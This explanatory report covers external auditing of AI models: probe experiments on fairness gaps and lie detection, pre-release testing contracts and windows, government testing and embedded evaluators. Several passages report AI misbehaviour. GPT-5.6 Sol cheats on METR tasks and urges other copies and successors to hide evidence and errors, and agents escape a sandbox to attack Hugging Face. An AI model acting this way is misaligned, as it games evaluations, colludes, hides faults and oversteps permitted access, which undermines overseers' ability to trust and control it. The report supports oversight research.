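The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small classifiers, programs that make a yes-or-no prediction, and gave them gaps of different sizes. The probes estimated each gap using 4 to 100 queries. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit from deeper access makes sense because the gap is a difference between outputs, which a black-box auditor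 already sees. An auditor with this task should ask for more queries before asking to see inside the model.

In the second task, the developer cheats by returning the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor sent. A company could do this to make a biased model look fair. Goyal and colleagues made the fraud hard to spot by choosing a substitute input that produced the opposite answer with similar confidence.

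They scored this task by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The probe gives every answer a suspicion score, and the curve shows what share of honest answers the auditor would wrongly flag to catch a given share of dishonest ones. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUROC can still mean many false alarms when dishonest answers are rare. If 10 answers in 1,000 are dishonest, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers will raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

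Probes given only the prediction scored about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of their size or number of queries, because a bare "yes" doesn't reveal anything about the input that produced it. Access to the score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The average with all of this access was still only about 0.7, although it includes probes limited to a single query per model.

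The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Goyal and colleagues used an existing collection of transcripts in which hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise got right. The probes saw the question and the reply but not the instructions.

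The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. The layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average and each further layer added 0.01 or less, so a developer could have withheld the rest with almost no effect on this audit. The pattern did not hold for every model, so a rule about access that suits one may be wrong for another. Probes that read only the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral, where deeper layers kept helping and more transcripts could make up for missing layers.

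Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on kinds of lie outside their training data. In one, a model pretends not to know something when a user states a harmful purpose. In another, it changes its usual answer under that sort of pressure. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the unfamiliar ones. On the lies where a model changes its answer, the probes for the Llama and Mistral models did no better than chance. There, performance peaked when probes used only a summary of the output probabilities, and fell modestly as hidden layers were added. When probes had access to the model's internals, more transcripts also made them slightly worse on unfamiliar lies, on average.

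A plausible explanation is that the probes had partly learned to detect traces of the instruction to lie, which are missing when a model lies without being told to. Deeper access gives an auditor's tools more detail to learn from, including details that are useful only in the training examples. An auditor who reported the 0.99 alone would seriously mislead the public. But auditors with access to hidden layers can choose not to use them, so the result is a poor reason to refuse deep access, though it does show that auditors need to use it carefully.

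The experiment has clear limits. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers, which are very far from a frontier model. The third used real language models, but they were open-weight, and researchers had staged the lies. The probes were simple, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might do better with the same resources. Some of their charts show the best of the 64 runs, chosen by performance on the test cases. This overstates how well the probes would do in a real audit, where the auditor has no answer key for choosing the best run.

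The experiment did not test access to fine-tuning, training data or documents, so it provides no evidence about the kind of access that matters most for the example claim. The paper cites an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. It suggests that auditors and companies could negotiate over several resources at once, with auditors accepting less access in exchange for more queries or computing power. Judging by the experiment's results, that trade would be fair for measuring a fairness gap but bad for catching a developer who swaps the answers.

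### Safeguards for deep access

Most proposals for AI audits borrow from other industries that let outsiders examine valuable secrets. The simplest approach is to have auditors work on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues suggest a secure facility there for auditors with unrestricted white-box access. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Charnock and colleagues add rooms for reading documents, escorts, background checks and temporary accounts that expire automatically. Working on-site takes time and money, and it can weaken auditors' independence from the company they are judging.

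Auditors can also divide the work so that no one of them learns everything. Brundage and colleagues describe the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, whose members read confidential papers but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. In an AI audit, two or three people could search the training files under a strict confidentiality agreement and tell their colleagues only how many test questions they found. Splitting the work makes the abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues warn about more likely, so someone on the team still has to combine the findings.

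Developers can also keep the weights on their own servers and run the auditor's programs there. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box access", because the auditor can carry out almost any test but cannot copy the model. In one version, auditors write and debug their tests on a mock model and then submit them to be run on the real one. Deciding what such a system may send back is hard, because a small sample of the weights would probably be harmless, but some combinations of weights and activations could let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for companies to object to particular requests and for someone to rule on the objections.

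Privacy-preserving tools are meant to protect both the auditor and the developer. One is the trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose maker vouches for the code that runs in it. The auditor's tests run on the developer's model inside this area, and each side receives only the agreed result. This also hides the test questions from the developer, who could otherwise prepare the model for them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have tried such a system on Nvidia chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, they had used it only on small models not in commercial service. Charnock and colleagues think such tools will probably have to become more efficient and less cumbersome before auditors can rely on them at scale.

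Hurel and colleagues match safeguards to risks, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They recommend sealed processors, systems that block file exports, and logs of every session to guard against theft. Contracts would require auditors to destroy data after the audit and forbid them from collecting answers to train a rival model. Much of what else they recommend is ordinary computer security, such as hardware keys and passwords that expire when the audit ends, because a stolen or forgotten account raises the risk at every level of access. They make developers responsible for the technical measures and treat most of the procedures and all the contract terms as a joint responsibility.

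Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project. Hurel and colleagues present their risk ratings as indicative judgements and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their real examples, such as a Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets, did not involve auditors, so the report gives little evidence of how often auditors leak anything. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own staff may be the greater danger, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another and employees take what they know with them.

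Developers have another reason to limit auditors' access, which better security would not remove. A thorough audit may find that the model performs poorly or that the company managed its risks badly, which could damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. Casper and colleagues expected developers to keep limiting access for as long as the law allowed.

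## Testing before release under contract

Most outsiders who test a closed model before its release do so under a contract with its developer. The contract determines which version of the model they test, for how long, and what they may publish.

### The usual route

The developer starts by choosing an evaluator and a question. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work. Some outside organisations run their own tests for a dangerous ability, such as hacking. Others review the company's methods and results without repeating the tests. Individual specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in a survey about how much it helped.

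The evaluator then signs a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts, which allow evaluators to publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing. Everything an unreleased model produces is confidential under the contracts, as are the evaluator's results and the contract terms. One excerpt exempts research on the publicly released version. An evaluator who fails to get approval could therefore repeat the tests on that version, but only with its safeguards in place.

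Next, the developer gives the evaluator access to a late checkpoint through a programming interface, and the evaluator runs tests on it for days or weeks. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators a model it intends to release. OpenAI says it provides deeper access, such as a helpful-only version, when an evaluation requires it.

Evaluators often report early findings while the developer can still change the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one case. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, got access on 26 October 2026. Four days later, it reported preliminary findings that an early variant, tested without the public product's filters, rarely refused to help evade the safety screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request. The variants with full safeguards had refused all along, so the change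 restored a second layer of protection. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

Finally, the developer reviews the evaluator's text and puts a summary in the system card, the report it publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said it shows evaluators its summaries before publication but makes the final decision on what the card contains. Some evaluators also publish their own reports.

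### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" (helpful-only) version. METR could also read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up the model with Codex, its coding agent, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

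This is generous black-box access, but it includes neither the weights nor the training data, so METR could not have checked the example claim directly.

METR set out to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths, scores the attempts and fits a curve to the results. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup, though it thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect the rate.

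The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts. METR normally counts them as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them left several of the most informative long tasks without data and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

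It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on figures from the company being evaluated.

METR's judgement of the model's conduct also depended on information from OpenAI, which had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved during internal use, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide its faults. It said that ruling this out requires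 deep access to internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide but embedded evaluators are supposed to have.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says both sides understood informally that the review was for confidential information, and that METR did not change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The post's frank account of cheating suggests that OpenAI did not abuse its power in this case. Readers can infer little from it about other cases, because the public would not see a report that a developer had blocked.

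SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows why the railfree version matters. The launch candidate refused outright to do a task on evading DNA screening, while the railfree version scored higher on it than any model SecureBio had tested before. After the limited release, SecureBio also tested the model's safeguards and found that it refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, compared with over 90% for the best models.

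### OpenAI's guide for evaluators

A few weeks before METR's post, OpenAI published its view of how outsiders should test models, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). In it, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which of three claims they are testing: that a model can do something, that its safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack, or that it outperforms another model under equal conditions.

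The claim being tested affects which harness an evaluator should use. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. To find out what a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest realistic harness. A fair comparison between models requires the same harness or set of harnesses for each one. In tests of safeguards, the attacker should have the resources that a real attacker would have.

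Test results also depend on how much text a model is allowed to process. When AISI raised the limit in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. The guide says evaluators should present such a score as a lower bound.

The guide also lists ways a score can mislead. A model may exploit a flaw in the scoring, refuse the task, underperform on purpose or already know the answer from training, and some tasks are broken. For example, METR's first estimate for the earlier GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. The guide recommends that reports show how much a result depends on such decisions, as METR did with its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

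The guide recommends private or newly written tasks to guard against a model having already seen the answers. In its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio says it also keeps some tasks entirely to itself and compares a model's scores on those tasks with its scores on the rest. It forbids developers to train on any of its tests and withholds the solutions to its private ones. An unexplained gap between the two scores would be evidence that a developer had broken the rule, and SecureBio could find it without seeing any training data. The method works only for SecureBio's own tests, so it cannot verify a developer's claims about a public benchmark.

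OpenAI says it advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models and gives them reasoning traces where needed. The guide offers sound advice on running a test, but most of its requirements apply to the evaluator. It sets no minimum time for testing and gives evaluators no right to publish.

### How long evaluators get

The table shows testing windows for 11 releases. The figures for releases up to April 2026 come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by the blogger miclchen that quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. Miclchen compiled the list with help from an AI model and spot-checked the entries. SecureBio's report confirms the dates for GPT-5.5. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a SecureBio disclosure covered in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

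| Model | Release | Evaluator | Documented window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
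| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 working days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report |

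The European Union's code of practice for AI developers describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that evaluators often need at least that long for substantially new systems. Of the evaluations in the table, GPT-5's came closest to 20 working days. METR first got access four weeks before release and worked on the evaluation for three weeks. These evaluations may not be typical of the industry, because many developers and evaluators do not disclose their dates.

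Evaluators who get too little time have to narrow their assessments or decline to give one. SecureBio narrowed its assessment of GPT-6 Astra to fit the five working days it had agreed to, then received only four. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Short windows also make it harder to follow OpenAI's advice to use strong harnesses and large budgets, so evaluators may underestimate what a model can do.

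Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power, which he said lets them "almost dictate terms". An evaluator who turns down a four-day window may not get to test the model at all.

### Testing by government institutes

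The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Developers often give it versions without some of their safeguards, and it publishes some findings itself. For example, its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published two weeks after the newer model's release, reports tests with the cyber safeguards switched off on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted vulnerabilities.

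In 2026, AISI's access came to depend on the American government as well as on the companies. In September, newspapers reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relays an October report in the Telegraph that the American government had dropped its request. That month Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

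The American centre, CAISI, also works through voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

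In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a second, classified track for models with advanced hacking abilities. The order asks participating developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model even to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

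The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary testing framework, but it disclosed neither the text nor the measures it would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

These arrangements are less voluntary than they sound. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government had asked for time to assess it. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over similar concerns. Private evaluators have no comparable way to delay a release.

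However, the public learns less from the American centre than it used to. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its evaluations. Two unnamed former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its testers may see more than any private evaluator does, but buyers cannot base decisions on unpublished findings.

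### How the developers compare

OpenAI discloses the most about its terms, which is partly why its short testing periods are well documented. Anthropic has given METR, Apollo Research and both government institutes access to its models, but some of its testing periods are among the shortest on record. Google gave outside testers black-box access to Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024, according to a technical report that miclchen quotes. Google has since joined the American testing programme and given AISI access to Argon.

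xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had not commissioned any independent testing of dangerous abilities before releasing the model in question. Its 2026 agreement with the American centre is therefore a real change. NIST did not list Meta among the new partners in May 2026, and Meta was not party to the earlier agreements either. In September, Meta signed the voluntary White House document in which six companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reports.

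In the same 2025 survey, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported better terms for evaluators than OpenAI did, but outsiders have only Zhipu's word for them. Zhipu reported more than three weeks of access, no limits on the number of queries, and some evaluators who could publish without its approval. OpenAI reported more than two weeks of access, a cap on queries, and a requirement that it approve anything published about the pre-release tests. Zhipu declined to name its evaluators and wrote that it "intends" to share its model with them, so it is unclear whether any testing had happened. Outsiders can check OpenAI's answers against reports by METR and others.

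### Why developers keep access narrow

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, argues that outside assessments can complement internal testing but not replace it, because a company's own teams know its systems best. That is a good reason to keep internal tests, but not a reason to show outsiders less. If anything, evaluators who know a system less well need more time and more help from the people who built it.

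Security is a more serious concern. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had exceeded the intended limits of tests by AISI and the security firm Irregular, and reached the real internet while some safeguards were lowered. It promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards. Both evaluators found the problems in their own tests and told OpenAI. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access but had not clearly told the models how they could use it, and Irregular had misconfigured its test environment. Better isolation would address both failures without giving evaluators a weaker version of the model.

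Deep access also takes staff time and expensive equipment. Before OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained them further on harmful material to estimate the worst a criminal could do with them. It asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the big laboratories have the necessary infrastructure. The review took several weeks, and OpenAI says it changed its final procedure in response and explained why it rejected some recommendations. This is a sensible compromise for very costly experiments, though the reviewers still depended on OpenAI to run them properly.

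Evaluators largely accept that developers need to protect trade secrets. METR calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive information. SecureBio lets developers flag confidential details for removal, but says they have no authority to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes anything, it says whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. It also tells readers when its access was too limited.

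OpenAI's published contract excerpts are harder to reconcile with that policy. They require OpenAI's written approval for publication and do not limit its reasons for refusing. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but a dispute about accuracy can easily become a dispute about conclusions. A narrower clause could let the company remove trade secrets while leaving evaluators free to publish their judgement. METR says the review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report worked roughly this way in practice.

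## Evaluators working inside the laboratories

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers into its offices to investigate. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. They were embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with access to its internal systems.

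The investigation covered seven agreed questions. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they had to reconstruct events from records such as transcripts of the agents' work. Reuters reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have had to write their report from the less complete set.

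In that report, METR said that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The main aim seemed to be learning how the exercise was scored.

Three people could not read all of these records in six days, which made their access much less useful. Mother Jones quotes them as saying they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

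OpenAI had the right to redact the report and used it to remove non-public information. METR and Redwood also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Emphasis and tone matter a great deal when readers cannot see the evidence. The researchers said that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also chose to disclose that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

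### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood also examined the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher for the project, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

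They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The findings are good evidence that embedded work can be useful, because within three weeks two people found faults that the company's own staff had missed or not yet dealt with. These faults were in the software around the model, so someone who could only send prompts to the finished model would have had little chance of finding them.

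OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future. The summary came out on 22 October and described the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it was at least three months out of date. OpenAI had been expanding the system even during the review.

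### The case for working inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why outsiders should examine more than the final checkpoint. A model can cause harm inside the company long before its release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for instance on whether monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to an alarm. The third reason is evaluation awareness, which means that a model detects that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

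The Hugging Face breach supports the first reason well because it happened during development, much earlier than a typical pre-release test. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as an employee. It had an interest in that conclusion, having spent the previous months preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But readers don't have to trust Apollo on timing, because nobody can learn what an earlier version of a model did inside a company by testing the finished one from outside.

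In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Charnock, Casper and six colleagues argue that evaluators on the premises can examine more while the developer keeps tighter security. They recommend that developers start with three subjects: how they monitor their internal agents, which security controls and permissions they apply to those agents, and whether their models are aligned, meaning that the models behave as intended. They want the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns.

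### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded with a similar pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman as promising "employee-like access" to internal systems. That promise is demanding because an ordinary employee can usually read internal messages, ask a colleague an awkward question and follow up on the answer without asking permission each time.

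The two companies also made promises about publication. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters. OpenAI added that companies and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing, that evaluators should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and that companies should be able to protect sensitive information.

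OpenAI set out four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Computer security researchers commonly allow such a delay because announcing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. This reasoning applies less well to findings about a company's conduct. If an evaluator found that managers had ignored a failed test, attackers would have no software flaw to exploit, and a delay could keep the finding from the public until after the model's release.

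In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the laboratories and protection from retaliation. The companies' promises, as Reuters describes them, do not include protection from retaliation. This protection matters because a developer can punish an evaluator without breaking any agreement, by not inviting it back.

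At the end of the month, President Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The one-page document lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but does not specify how to carry it out, so a company could claim to have kept its word by commissioning a four-day test of a finished model or by opening its records to outsiders for a year.

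Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When it announced the choice in September, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". In November, METR, another outside group, published an assessment of how much Anthropic's use of AI speeds up its development of new models. NPR describes the speed-up as significant and says the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI without human help. Testing a model's answers could not have measured the speed-up, because it concerns how the company works.

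### The October dispute over publication

The pledges left much to negotiate. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two unnamed people cited by Reuters. One of them said that talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the embedded teams at work. Another was to stop an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

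Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and would decide what to publish. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the reviewers learned how its models operate and built a working relationship. The public can learn least from the reputations of new evaluators, who would also have the least freedom to publish under this policy. If Anthropic counts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as new, Faculty would need Anthropic's approval to publish.

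OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summary of the monitoring review, published later that month, was an exception.

The difference between approving a report and redacting it also depends on what counts as confidential. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model learned to deceive because of how its developer rewarded it in training. The reward method is probably a trade secret, but it is also the main evidence for the finding. If the developer redacted it, the evaluator could still publish the conclusion, but readers would have to accept it on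 trust.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first group of "embedded assessors" on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

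Two of the evaluators, Apollo Research and Transluce, explain their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes much of what OpenAI announced about the others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | Question | Models and records | Duration, staff and payment | Publication |
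|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developer, and would the safeguards detect it? | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; they may speak to employees whom OpenAI authorises | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain their effect |
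| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce unintended behaviour? A second assessment would examine monitoring | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access and resources | OpenAI says reports on this first phase will follow |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models with their raw chain of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves Transluce's team; Transluce takes no payment | One report under Transluce's editorial control; OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |
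| Goodfire | What do models' internals reveal about problems during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Interpretability researchers work with Goodfire's own software | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

Apollo's subject is "subversion", by which it means a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it, or those of its successors. It will test four claims:

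1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Demanding evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The other claims depend partly on the last one. If a model could reason about subversion without anyone noticing, a clean record of internal use might mean only that nobody had caught the model misbehaving. The concern is plausible. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

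To examine the claim about training, Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, along with results from reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards the models received and, where available, their reasoning. It can also query intermediate checkpoints. Apollo can use these records to check which behaviour OpenAI rewarded, whereas an evaluator with only the finished model would have to infer this from the model's answers.

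Apollo can examine only the claims, models and periods that it has agreed with OpenAI. A finding that models had not attempted subversion would cover only the agreed models during the agreed months. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo also could not use its access to training data to check the example claim about test questions, because OpenAI provides that data only for questions about subversion.

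METR has more freedom to choose what to look for, but its scope is narrower because it covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. It is looking for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. This freedom is valuable because if a developer sets every question in advance, the evaluation can cover only risks the developer has already thought of.

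METR's second assessment would test whether OpenAI's systems can recognise such behaviour. METR and OpenAI were still discussing its scope in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

In October, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, which is roughly what Altman had promised in September. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the alignment assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

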